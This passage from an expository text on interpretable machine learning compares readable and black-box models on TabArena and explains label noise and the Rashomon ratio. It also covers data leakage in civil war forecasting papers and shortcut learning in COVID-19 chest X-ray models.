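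TabArena's selection also affects how to read the results of Billa and colleagues. Erickson and colleagues examined all 450 PMLB datasets, among other sources, and kept just 13 regression tasks in total. Billa and colleagues used 137. They removed datasets tagged as synthetic but seem to have missed some. Of PMLB's 271 regression datasets, 180 come from physics equations and Friedman functions. That leaves only 91, so at least 46 of the 137 seem to be artificial. One of Friedman's standard functions is a sum of single-feature curves and one pair term, which is exactly the form an EBM fits. Some of the EBM's lead in regression may come from such data.

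### Measuring the gap with Elo and improvability

TabArena scores models in two main ways. The first is Elo, a rating system from chess. Each dataset serves as a match between every two models, and the model with the lower error wins. The ratings R then give the expected chance that model A beats model B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

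Elo ignores the size of a win. A second score, called improvability, measures how much lower the best model's error is on a dataset:

$$\text{improvability}=\frac{\text{error}-\text{best error}}{\text{error}}\times 100\%$$

TabArena averages a model's improvability over the datasets, so a model that was best on every dataset would score 0%. TabArena measures error as 1 − AUC for two-class problems and as root mean squared error for regression. Root mean squared error is a typical distance between the prediction and the true value that gives extra weight to large misses.

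*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full 99-entry leaderboard as of October 2026. In the selection below, "tuned" means TabArena tried many settings, and "ensembled" means it averaged the predictions of several of the resulting models.

| Entry | Elo | Improvability, all 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 1,948 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
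| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 17.1% | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

LightGBM, a popular form of boosted trees, leads the EBM by 156 points, so it should have the lower error on about 71% of datasets (1/(1 + 10^(−156/400)) = 0.71). LimiX-2, one of the new tabular foundation models, leads the EBM by 694 points, so its expected win rate is 98%.

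The improvability figures show how large these wins are. Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.85 on some dataset, so its error is 0.15. If the best model's error is 20.6% lower, it is 0.15 × 0.794 = 0.119, giving an AUC of 0.881. If LightGBM and LimiX-2 also had their average improvability on this dataset, their AUCs would be about 0.856 and 0.877. This conversion is rough, because an average over 51 datasets may not hold for any one of them, but it suggests that the EBM loses little accuracy compared with boosted trees and a good deal more compared with LimiX-2.

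The older finding that simple models have more than 90% of the best model's predictive power can describe nearly the same gap as an improvability of about a fifth. Hand measured predictive power by how much a model reduces the error of always guessing the most common class. If guessing this way is wrong 40% of the time and the best model is wrong 10% of the time, the best model removes 30 percentage points of error. A simple model with 90% of its predictive power removes 27 and is wrong 13% of the time. Its improvability would be (13 − 10)/13, or 23%, slightly worse than the EBM's average.

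Whether the EBM's loss is acceptable also depends on the task. Separate Elo ratings for classification and regression imply that LightGBM beats the EBM on 66% of classification datasets and 89% of regression datasets, although the regression figure is uncertain because it is based on only 13 datasets. This fits Billa and colleagues' finding that the choice of method matters more in regression.

The EBM's score may overstate the accuracy of the version that a person would read. In regression, the average of several additive models is also additive, but averaging predicted probabilities in classification generally doesn't produce an additive model, because the curves add up on the log-odds scale. The entry that is tuned but not ensembled scores almost as well, with an Elo of 1,220 and an improvability of 21.2%, but it also averages eight EBMs, each fitted to a different seven-eighths of the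 training data. The leaderboard has no entry for a single EBM, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a reader would lose by using one.

### What the foundation models changed

In TabArena's first leaderboard, from 2025, the tuned and ensembled EBM had an improvability of 14.4%. Improvability compares each model with the best one available, and the leaderboard has since added much stronger models, mostly tabular foundation models. The rise to 20.6% therefore doesn't mean that EBMs became less accurate.

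An ordinary model learns from one table. A tabular foundation model first trains on a huge number of tables and learns a general way of predicting from examples. TabAbax, the model that Cheng and colleagues developed, trains entirely on artificial tables. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Choose the number of rows and columns, and draw a random network of variables in which some influence others.
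2. Give each variable a random function of the variables that influence it, and generate the rows.
3. Make some variables the visible features and another the outcome. Discard the table if the features don't predict the outcome.
4. Hide the outcome in some rows and train the model to predict it from the rest of the table.
5. Repeat this with millions of tables.

A hospital could then give the trained model the records of 1,000 past patients, including their outcomes, and the record of one new patient without an outcome. The model predicts the new patient's outcome without changing its 29 million parameters. It has no curve for age or blood pressure that the hospital could print, because it computes each prediction from the whole table of past patients.

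TabAbax came eleventh on TabArena, with an Elo of 1,676 and an improvability of 11.1%. It was never trained on real tables, so this result can't come from having seen the benchmark's data before. Kumo-Tabular, another foundation model, has the highest rating at 1,957, just above LimiX-2. The claim that readable models lose no accuracy on tables was reasonable against the black boxes of 2024, but it no longer holds on TabArena's datasets.

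However, TabArena covers only datasets that suit a random split. Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, some of which have test cases from later dates or new groups. LimiX-2 leads LightGBM there by 139 Elo points, which gives it an expected win rate of 69%, compared with 96% on TabArena. None of the 41 entries is an EBM. Nobody has shown that EBMs stay close to boosted trees under these conditions, but if they do, they would trail LimiX-2 by much less than on TabArena.

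In a 2026 benchmark of clinical prediction tasks, TabPFN, the best-known family of tabular foundation models, beat the best established method in only 16.7% of the tasks. This is a demanding test because TabPFN had to beat whichever established method did best on each task. If six methods were equally good, each would come first in about one task in six, or 16.7%. The result doesn't show that TabPFN was worse than any particular rival, and the best established method may itself have been a black box. But if TabPFN had been far ahead of the others, it would have won much more often.

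### Why noisy outcomes can favour simple models

Noise is one explanation for the difference between benchmarks. Rudin argues that noisy outcomes push analysts towards simpler models, drawing on earlier work with Lesia Semenova and others.

It relies on the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of a whole class of models F that belongs to the Rashomon set, meaning that their error is within a small tolerance of the best:

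$$\text{Rashomon ratio}=\frac{|\text{Rashomon set}|}{|F|}$$

If a class has infinitely many models, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts. A high ratio means good models are common in the class, so a search restricted to readable models is more likely to find a good one.

Semenova, Rudin and colleagues set out the steps in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023):

1. **Noise makes errors more variable.** Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and chance then flips 20% of the labels. The model is now wrong on 26%, because 2% of all labels are cases it had wrong that flip in its favour, and 18% are cases it had right that flip against it. The variance of its error on a single case, e(1 − e), rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
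2. **More variable errors make overfitting worse.** On 500 cases, the standard error of the measured error rate rises from 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points. With many candidate models, some will look good on the training data by luck.
3. **The analyst chooses a simpler class.** Cross-validation shows that the complex models do worse on held-out data, so the analyst limits the depth of the trees or the number of terms.
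4. **The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio.** A smaller share of its models is bad, so a larger share is close to the best.

To illustrate the last step, suppose the outcome matches one yes-or-no feature in 80% of cases. Four rules can use that feature: predict yes, predict no, copy the feature or reverse it. Only copying comes within one percentage point of the best error, so the ratio is 1/4. Adding an irrelevant second feature that is "yes" for half of the cases in each group creates four combinations of features and 16 possible rules. Still only one rule is good enough, so the ratio drops to 1/16.

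This step depends on the tolerance, though. If the first feature is also split evenly between yes and no, and the tolerance is 15 percentage points, five of the 16 rules qualify, because changing the prediction for any one of the four combinations adds exactly 15 points to the error. Only one of the four simple rules qualifies, as before, so the larger class now has the higher ratio (5/16 compared with 1/4).

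The argument also assumes that the noise consists of random flips that don't depend on the patient, whereas real recording errors are often more common for some groups. Its third step describes what careful analysts do and is not a theorem. A high ratio doesn't guarantee that any of the good models is readable, so the argument also requires that simple models can approximate the complex ones. If the true rule depends on five features at once, an additive model with pairwise interactions may miss it, however noisy the data are.

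The third step in particular may not hold for foundation models. An analyst restricts an ordinary complex model because one dataset isn't enough to tell which of its many patterns are real. A foundation model has already learned from other tables which patterns are plausible, so it might overfit less even without such a restriction. It could then keep its accuracy advantage on fairly noisy data.

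That advantage may shrink when the signal is very weak. Cheng and colleagues discard artificial tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict, and they warn that this could make TabAbax less accurate on noisy real data. The modest clinical results for TabPFN are consistent with this warning, but TabPFN is a different model and its results may have other causes.

### Wrong test labels make the gap look smaller

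Noise also affects a comparison after training, because wrong labels in the test data bring two models' scores closer together even if the models don't change.

Take a two-class problem and a model whose true error rate is e. Suppose each test label is wrong with probability r, whatever the case and whatever the model predicted. The model then appears to be wrong in two situations. Either it is wrong and the label is right, or it is right and the label is wrong. Its measured error is

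$$e' = e(1-r)+(1-e)r = r+(1-2r)e$$

For two models A and B, the r in front cancels out:

$$e'_A-e'_B=(1-2r)(e_A-e_B)$$

If a readable model has a true error of 10% and a black box 6%, the gap is four percentage points. With 10% of the test labels wrong, the measured errors are 18.0% and 14.8%, a gap of 3.2 points. With 25% wrong, the measured gap is two points. With 50% wrong, the labels carry no information and every model scores the same.

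AUC can shrink much more when the outcome is rare. Suppose 10% of patients die and 10% of all labels are wrong. Among 1,000 patients, 90 of the 100 deaths keep the correct label, but 90 survivors are also labelled as deaths. Half of the apparent deaths are therefore false. If α is the share of false cases among those labelled positive and β the share among those labelled negative, the measured AUC is

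$$\text{AUC}'=(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUC}+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

Here α is 0.5 and β is about 0.012, so the gap between two models shrinks by slightly more than half. If two models had true scores of 0.85 and 0.88, their scores would appear to differ by less than 0.015.

Checking the labels can therefore reveal that a readable model was less accurate all along. A hospital that compares models on uncorrected billing codes might find them equally accurate and choose the readable one, then discover that it is less accurate once doctors review the codes. The review would make the readable model look worse, but it would improve the decision because the difference in true accuracy matters for patients.

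This has two limits. First, relabelling removes recording errors but not real chance. If a patient with a 5% risk dies, the label is correct and no review will change it. Second, the derivation assumes that label errors are unrelated to the models' mistakes. If a clerk systematically miscodes one group of patients and the black box learns that pattern, the wrong labels will favour the black box, and correcting them could reduce or reverse its lead. TabArena's curators did not check individual labels, so its leaderboard doesn't show which effect is more common.

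### Recovering some of the lost accuracy

An additive model loses accuracy when it has the wrong pair terms or too few of them. The pneumonia model uses the pairs that best explained the errors left by the single-feature curves. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) presents TabDistill, which uses a foundation model to find the pairs instead.

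Two features interact in a model if changing both has a different effect from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Suppose a foundation model gives a patient a log-odds score of −3.0. Raising the breathing rate alone changes it to −2.5, and raising the age alone changes it to −2.2. Without an interaction, raising both would give −1.7. If the model returns −1.0 instead, the extra 0.7 is the interaction. An analyst can look for the pairs with the largest interactions and give them to an additive model, which then learns its own curves and surfaces from the data.

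The finished model contains no part of the foundation model, so a person can still read every term directly, which avoids the faithfulness problem of post-hoc explanations. But the finished model can't recover patterns that need three or more features at once, and each added pair of features is another surface to inspect.

Koike argues that the pair surfaces in an EBM are often too irregular for people to interpret or check against expert knowledge. *BAM* proposes an alternative that limits each pair term to one smooth hill or valley. With 15 such terms, the model's error on the bike-sharing records was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for the EBM without pairs and 49.4 for the EBM with them. On the house prices, it did slightly worse than even the EBM without pairs. So there can also be a trade-off between accuracy and comprehensibility among readable models, and its size varies by dataset as much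 as the accuracy gap to black boxes does.

Another approach is to use a readable model only where it works well. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) studies models that send each case either to a readable part or to a black box. The readable part could be a decision tree in which some branches end in "defer" instead of a prediction.

In an invented example, a decision tree and a black box are both 95% accurate on the 70% of patients who are easy to judge. On the remaining 30%, the tree is 70% accurate and the black box 80%. The tree alone is right in 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% = 87.5% of cases. If it defers the hard cases to the black box, accuracy rises to 90.5%, the same as using the black box for everyone. Doctors can then follow the predictions for most patients and see why the tree deferred the others.

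Patients whose cases are deferred get a black-box prediction, even though theirs are the cases in which a doctor would most want to check the reasoning. Finding the easy cases is also harder in practice than in the example, because the analyst has to estimate from limited data where the two models are equally good. A hospital could send the hard cases to a specialist instead, but it would then need to consider how accurate the specialist is on the cases the tree defers and whether the specialist has time for them.

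### Even a decision tree can explain too much

These comparisons count a model as readable because of its form. The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva has questioned whether that is enough, even for decision trees. In *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva showed that the path from the top of a tree to a prediction can contain conditions that don't affect the result.

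Suppose a model rates pneumonia patients as high-risk if they are over 80 with low blood pressure, or if they have cancer and are breathing fast. A tree can represent this rule by asking about age first, then about blood pressure for patients over 80, and then about cancer and breathing where necessary. Consider an 85-year-old with normal blood pressure, cancer and fast breathing. The path to "high risk" is:

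> over 80 → normal blood pressure → cancer → fast breathing

Only the last two conditions matter, because the model classifies any patient with cancer and fast breathing as high-risk, whatever their age and blood pressure. A doctor who took the whole path as the explanation might think the patient's age, or even their normal blood pressure, had contributed.

Izza and colleagues look for a smallest sufficient explanation, a set of conditions that guarantees the prediction and from which nothing can be removed. They prove that a path in a decision tree can be arbitrarily longer than such an explanation. In their experiments with standard tree-learning tools, most of the trees had some redundant paths.

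Despite this objection, a tree is less opaque than a neural network. Its path is faithful even when redundant, because every step is part of the model's actual calculation. A computer can also shorten the path quickly by removing one condition at a time and restoring it if any branch consistent with the remaining conditions leads to a different prediction. For the 85-year-old, this removes age and blood pressure and leaves cancer and fast breathing.

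But the shortened explanation may not be unique. If the same patient also had low blood pressure, then age and blood pressure together would be enough to explain the prediction, and so would cancer and fast breathing. The doctor would then have two correct explanations for one prediction, even though the model fits on a single page.

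## Civil war forecasts whose advantage over simple models came from data errors

TabArena's curators removed datasets whose leakage they couldn't repair. Without such checks, leakage can create a false accuracy gap between complex and simple models. This happened in political science, where several papers reported that complex models forecast civil wars much better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, re-analysed these papers and found that the advantage came almost entirely from leakage.

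A search of the literature from 2016 to May 2021 found 12 papers that predicted civil war, used a train-test split and shared their complete code and data. Reading the code revealed errors in four of them. These four were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, and all four had appeared in top-ten journals in the field.

### Four papers and their scores

Each row of the data is usually one country in one year. The features include the country's wealth, population and political system, and the outcome is whether a civil war began. Three of the four papers used a dataset by Hegre and Sambanis with 7,140 country-years, and a war began in 116 (1.6%) of them. Always predicting peace would be right 98.4% of the time, so these papers relied on AUC instead of accuracy.

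- Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset Data*, compared a random forest with three logistic regression models from earlier research. In cross-validation, the forest had an AUC of 0.91 and the others 0.77 to 0.82. They also tested the models on new data for the years after 2000.
- Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), in *Do the robot*, built another random forest and tested it on the years after 1988.
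- Yu Wang (2018), in a comment on the first paper, corrected one of its errors and reported an even higher AUC for boosted trees.
- Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) wrote mainly about forecasting US Supreme Court decisions, but also tried boosted trees on a different civil war dataset. Their outcome was whether a war was under way, which was true in 918 of 6,610 country-years.

The corrected scores come from the appendix to an earlier version of the re-analysis, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). The table shows the scores of the best complex model and the best logistic regression in each paper, before and after correction.

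| Paper | Wars in test data | Complex model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 19 | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 29 | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Yu Wang | 116 | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (accuracy) | 918 war-years | 99.0% → 97.4% | 98.7% → 97.2% |

In Wang's case, the complex model's lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later years, logistic regression did better, scoring 0.80 to the boosted trees' 0.77. The logistic models did this well even though their developers had designed them to explain past wars rather than predict new ones.

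The re-analysis gives no confidence intervals for the corrected scores. A standard approximation puts the standard error of an AUC at about 0.07 with 19 wars, 0.05 with 29 and 0.02 with 116. The first random forest's true AUC could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 (chance) to 0.78. In the first three papers, the corrected gap between the two kinds of model is smaller than the standard error of a single score. The corrected scores no longer support a large advantage for the more complex models, but they don't show that logistic regression is better or even as good.

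Small test sets are a problem in this field even without leakage. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without a significance test or measure of uncertainty. One of them, by Blair and Sambanis, had only 11 wars in its test data and reported an AUC of 0.85 for its preferred model. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC and found that the model had no significant advantage over any of its four rivals.

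The case shows that one reported trade-off between accuracy and simplicity was false. It is weak evidence about other subjects, and on TabArena's checked datasets the best complex models clearly outperform simple ones. Complex models might also forecast civil wars better than simple ones if the data were more detailed than one row per country and year.

### How filling in gaps leaked the outcome

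Three of the four errors involved imputation, or filling in missing values with estimates. In the Hegre and Sambanis data, 17.4% of the values were missing. Agricultural exports as a share of GDP, for example, were missing in about half of the rows.

Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps in their training and test data together, using an imputation method that also drew on the outcome. The method therefore filled a missing value in a war year with a number typical of war years, even in the test data. An invented example uses agricultural exports as a percentage of GDP as the feature. Joint imputation fills each gap with the average recorded value for the same outcome across both sets, while the sound method uses the average of the recorded training values and ignores the outcome.

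| Row | Set | Outcome | Recorded | Joint imputation | Sound imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training | Peace | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | Training | Peace | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| C | Training | Peace | – | 12 | 15.5 |
| D | Training | War | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | Training | War | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| F | Training | War | – | 14 | 15.5 |
| G | Test | Peace | – | 12 | 15.5 |
| H | Test | Peace | – | 12 | 15.5 |
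| I | Test | War | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| J | Test | War | – | 14 | 15.5 |

With sound imputation, G, H and J have the same value, so no model can tell the war from the two years of peace. With joint imputation, the value is 12 for peace and 14 for war, and a decision tree with enough questions can learn from the training rows that values near 12 indicate peace and values near 14 or below about 5 indicate war. It then classifies all four test rows correctly, with an AUC of 1.

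Logistic regression with one weight per feature can't do this, because its predicted risk has to rise or fall steadily as exports increase. If it rises, J ranks above the two peaceful years and I ranks below them. If it falls, I ranks above them and J below. The AUC is 0.5 either way. The flexible model's advantage therefore comes entirely from the leak, and neither model has learned anything about war.

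Kapoor and Narayanan found a similar pattern in the real data. The recorded export values for war and peace overlapped heavily, but the imputed values formed two separate peaks. In the test set, the values for peaceful years clustered close to the training data's peak for peace, while those for war years were spread almost evenly. A random forest could identify the narrow range associated with peace.

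The damage was severe because over 95% of the values in this test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 features had no recorded values in it. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error by using an imputation method that learned only from the training data, but with so few real values, even the corrected test could hardly distinguish a good model from a bad one. They say they don't endorse testing on such data.

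They also ran a simulation with 1,000 cases of each outcome and one feature, whose average was one standard deviation higher for war. The best possible rule for such data is right about 69% of the time. If 95% of the values are missing and those cases must be guessed, the best possible accuracy falls to about 51%. With joint imputation, however, the random forest's measured accuracy rose as more values went missing.

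Colaresi and Mahmood made the same error, as did Wang, without doing any imputation themselves. They downloaded the training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had imputed and split it into training and test sets, so the imputed values in each set already reflected outcomes in the other. In 777 rows, the original dataset didn't record whether a war had begun, but the imputed version listed peace.

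For these two papers, Kapoor and Narayanan went back to the original data and imputed the training and test sets separately. Some leakage probably remained, because the tool they used requires the outcome of every row it fills in. They say the corrected scores may be an upper bound, because a forecaster wouldn't have the whole test set at once. Any remaining leakage of this kind would tend to favour the complex models, so it doesn't weaken their conclusion.

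### Features that stood in for the outcome

Kaufman and colleagues used every column of their dataset except the outcome as a feature. Several of those columns recorded the same wars under other definitions. One was another research team's count of civil wars in progress, and another gave the estimated duration of a war that began that year. The duration was missing if no war had begun, and they replaced missing values with zeros, so any nonzero duration meant that a war had begun.

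Kapoor and Narayanan list 17 problematic columns and removed 13 of them. For the other four, which include population and GDP per person, they used the previous year's values, because a war can change the current year's figures. The boosted trees' accuracy then fell from 99.0% to 97.4%.

Wars tend to last for years, so a rule that predicts whatever happened the year before is right 97.5% of the time. None of the corrected models beat that rule. The paper had compared its models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time.

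These stand-ins helped both kinds of model. Logistic regression had reached 98.7%, since it can use a column that directly counts wars simply by giving it a large weight. In an early draft of the re-analysis, *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021), Kapoor and Narayanan suggested that leakage may favour complex models in comparisons, because it can create patterns that simple models cannot represent. The imputation errors fit this explanation well, but the stand-ins fit it much less, so the direction and size of the bias depend on the kind of leak.

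### A faithful explanation of an artefact

In the random forest of Muchlinski and colleagues, agricultural exports had the highest score on a standard measure of importance, which adds up how much each feature helps the trees separate the outcomes. About half of the values for agricultural exports were imputed, with the outcome as one of the inputs. A political scientist who didn't know this could easily have taken the score as evidence about the causes of civil war.

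The importance score could still be a faithful explanation, since the forest did rely on that feature. The same applies to an attribution for a single prediction. In the invented example, an attribution method could correctly attribute row H's low risk to its export value of 12, since the tree would predict war if the value were 14. But nobody recorded H's exports, so the explanation describes a number that the imputation method generated.

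Retraining the forest on the same file would probably produce the same explanation. Salgado and colleagues' check against the data would also miss the problem if it used the filled-in file, just as it would probably miss the asthma flaw.

A readable model could have made the problem easier to see. An additive model could learn the same false pattern, but its curve for agricultural exports would probably show a sharp dip at the values imputed for peaceful years. The intensive-care records with a drop in risk at exactly 332 had a similar flaw. A reader would still have to question the dip and check how many values were imputed.

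### Why earlier checks missed the leak

*Political Analysis*, the journal that published the 2016 paper, had its own replication process. Its editor, Gill, writes in *Adventures in Replication* (2018) that staff had rerun the analysis without finding the errors.

Two outside critiques followed. Wang noticed that some figures in the paper showed results for cases the forest had trained on. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, found a similar error and measured its effect by testing the forest on the years from 1990 to 2000. The forest's score fell from 0.43 to 0.07 on a version of the AUC that is more demanding for rare events, based on how many wars a model catches and how many of its alarms are right. They also found that the supposed predictions for the years after 2000 were random draws from the model's earlier predictions.

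In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Muchlinski and colleagues (2018) stood by their findings but admitted that two figures were wrong. They said the random draws appeared because a team member had posted the wrong code and data, and they supplied a reconstructed version that gave results similar to the original. They also objected that 1989 may be a particularly bad year to split the data, because the end of the Cold War changed the global pattern of civil wars.

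They cited Colaresi and Mahmood's results and Wang's replication as support, but both had used the imputed file, so neither was independent confirmation. The reconstructed code also contained the imputation error, which neither critique had identified, so the 2018 reply doesn't address the problem that later undid the result. Kapoor and Narayanan thank Muchlinski, Wang and Kaufman for helpful responses to their drafts, but don't report those responses.

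### Eight types of leakage and a form for finding them

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. They also propose a model info sheet, a form with 21 questions that researchers would fill in and publish with a paper. Researchers would have to argue that the test data played no part in training, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test cases represent those they make claims about.

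| Type of leakage | Example | Questions on the form |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring a model on its own training cases | 9–17 |
| Preparing both sets together | Joint imputation | 12–13 |
| Choosing features with the test data | Keeping the features that predict best across all cases | 14–15 |
| Duplicates | The same case in both sets | 10 |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it | 21 |
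| Training on the future | Shuffling the years before splitting the data | 20 |
| Related cases in both sets | Different observations of one patient | 11 |
| Unrepresentative test set | Leaving borderline cases out of a test for autism | 18–19 |

The last type is leakage only in a broad sense, because no information from the test data reaches the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes test results look too good.

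Their latest count, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* website, lists 648 affected papers in 30 fields as of May 2024, up from 294 papers in 17 fields in the published article. A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648. The total combines reviews that found problems, and many of them don't state how many papers they examined, so it isn't an error rate. The count is probably too low, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. It also depends on judgement: the 2022 version listed 62 affected papers from one radiology review, while the website lists 16.

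Kapoor and Narayanan report that the info sheet would have detected the leakage in all four civil war papers, but they already knew about the errors when they tested it. Colaresi and Mahmood could have honestly answered that they split their dataset before training, without realising that someone else had filled in its missing values before the split. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that authors can give wrong answers and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. In 2024 they and 17 other researchers published REFORMS, a 32-question checklist that also covers topics such as data quality and uncertainty.

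It is unclear whether such forms reduce errors. A 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, recommends the info sheets but doesn't measure their effect. Munna, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for women's reproductive health*, reviewed 116 studies from 2021 to 2025 and judged 83.6% of them at high risk of bias. That shows weak methods were still common after the info sheets appeared, but the review doesn't compare studies that used a checklist with studies that didn't. A journal could test the effect by requiring the form for a random half of its submissions and having experts check the code of all of them.

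## Medical image models trained on data pooled from many hospitals

In the civil war papers, the outcome leaked into the data through values that researchers had filled in. Medical images can reveal the outcome even when nobody has altered them, because the letters on an X-ray, the make of the scanner and the exact shade of a tissue dye vary between hospitals. If most images of sick patients come from one hospital and most images of healthy patients from another, a model can use these differences to predict who is sick without detecting signs of disease.

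In 2020, many researchers hurried to build models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They had very few images of infected patients, so they combined whatever public collections they could find.

### How the source of an image gives away the label

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of model that other groups had published. They put together two datasets from four public collections, each of which supplied only one label:

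| Dataset | Collection | COVID-19 positive | COVID-19 negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | GitHub-COVID | 408 | 0 |
| I | ChestX-ray14 | 0 | 112,120 |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | 1,596 | 0 |
| II | PadChest | 0 | 96,270 |

Dataset I was assembled in the same way as the training data for the published models. Its positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and its negative images came from a single US hospital. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer case, because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain and one research team had published both the positive and the negative collection. But the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

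A rule that looked only at which collection an image came from would classify every image in either dataset correctly. Milder imbalances also help such a rule. Let a be the share of positive images that come from source A, and b the share of negative images that do. Suppose a model gives every image from A the same high score and every other image the same low score. A random positive image outranks a random negative one if only the positive one comes from A, which has probability a(1 − b). Pairs from the same side tie and count as half. Adding these up gives

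$$\text{AUC}_{\text{source}}=\frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

In both of these datasets a is 1 and b is 0, so the AUC is 1. If hospital A supplied 400 positive and 100 negative images and hospital B the reverse, a would be 0.8 and b 0.2, and the model would reach an AUC of 0.8 without using any sign of disease. Anyone who has the counts can calculate this before training. A test on randomly held-out images would not reveal the problem, because the training and test sets would contain images from the same sources.

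### What happened at other hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a standard deep network pretrained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet. They kept all of a patient's X-rays on the same side of the train-test split, which prevented one common form of leakage. They then tested each model on new images from its own sources and from the other dataset.

| Training data | AUC on the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
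|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the first model's advantage over chance fell from 0.49 to 0.26, which is consistent with DeGrave and colleagues' statement that half of its predictive performance disappeared. A 2021 news article from their department, the University of Washington's Allen School, reported that accuracy fell by half, which overstates the drop. Pedrosa and colleagues, cited in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, also found high scores within COVID-19 datasets and much lower scores between them.

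DeGrave and colleagues also tried two simpler models, an older, smaller network and a logistic regression, but both lost as much performance at the new hospitals. The logistic regression used 1,024 features extracted by a network, so nobody could have read it like the pneumonia model. Still, the result shows that using a less complex model does not protect against an easy shortcut in the data.

DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether the gap arose because the two datasets defined the disease differently. X-rays in scientific papers probably show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish patients needed only a positive laboratory test to count as cases. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

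Shortcuts are therefore the most likely cause, but the size of the drop doesn't measure exactly how much the models relied on them. Different image processing could make real signs of disease look different at a new hospital, so even a model that used only the lungs would do worse. But some shortcuts still work at new hospitals. The networks could recognise a patient's sex there, and also whether the X-ray beam had passed through the chest from the front or the back. If men were more often positive in both datasets, a model could beat chance in both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, which is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly.

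### What saliency maps caught and missed

To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps with a method called Expected Gradients. It compares an X-ray x with X-rays x′ of uninfected patients from the training data. For each comparison, it blends the two images in a random proportion α and measures how strongly the output f responds to pixel i in the blend. The pixel's importance is the average over many comparisons:

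$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

If the model were just a weighted sum of pixels, this would equal the pixel's weight times its difference from the average uninfected X-ray.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the collections. Other maps highlighted the corners of the image or arrows that appeared only in the GitHub images. For one infected patient, the map highlighted only the diaphragm, the muscle below the lungs.

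A letter is easy to spot on a saliency map because it has a definite place, but many differences between hospitals are spread across the image. If all the positive images were slightly brighter, each of perhaps 50,000 pixels would receive a tiny share of the importance and no region would stand out. A highlighted lung is also ambiguous, since the network might be responding to pneumonia or to the way one hospital adjusts contrast. Janizek told the Allen School that a model can appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only after looking at many.

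DeGrave and colleagues therefore also trained networks to redraw X-rays. One network turned images of uninfected patients into images that looked as if they came from the positive collection, and another did the reverse. During training, two more networks learned to distinguish the redrawn images from real ones. An image redrawn in one direction and then back also had to match the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

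The redrawn "positive" images had cloudier lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19. But the networks also often added or removed letters and changed the brightness of the image borders. When DeGrave and colleagues gave the redrawn images to their original models, the models reliably predicted the opposite class. This test does not show how much each change contributed to the reversal.

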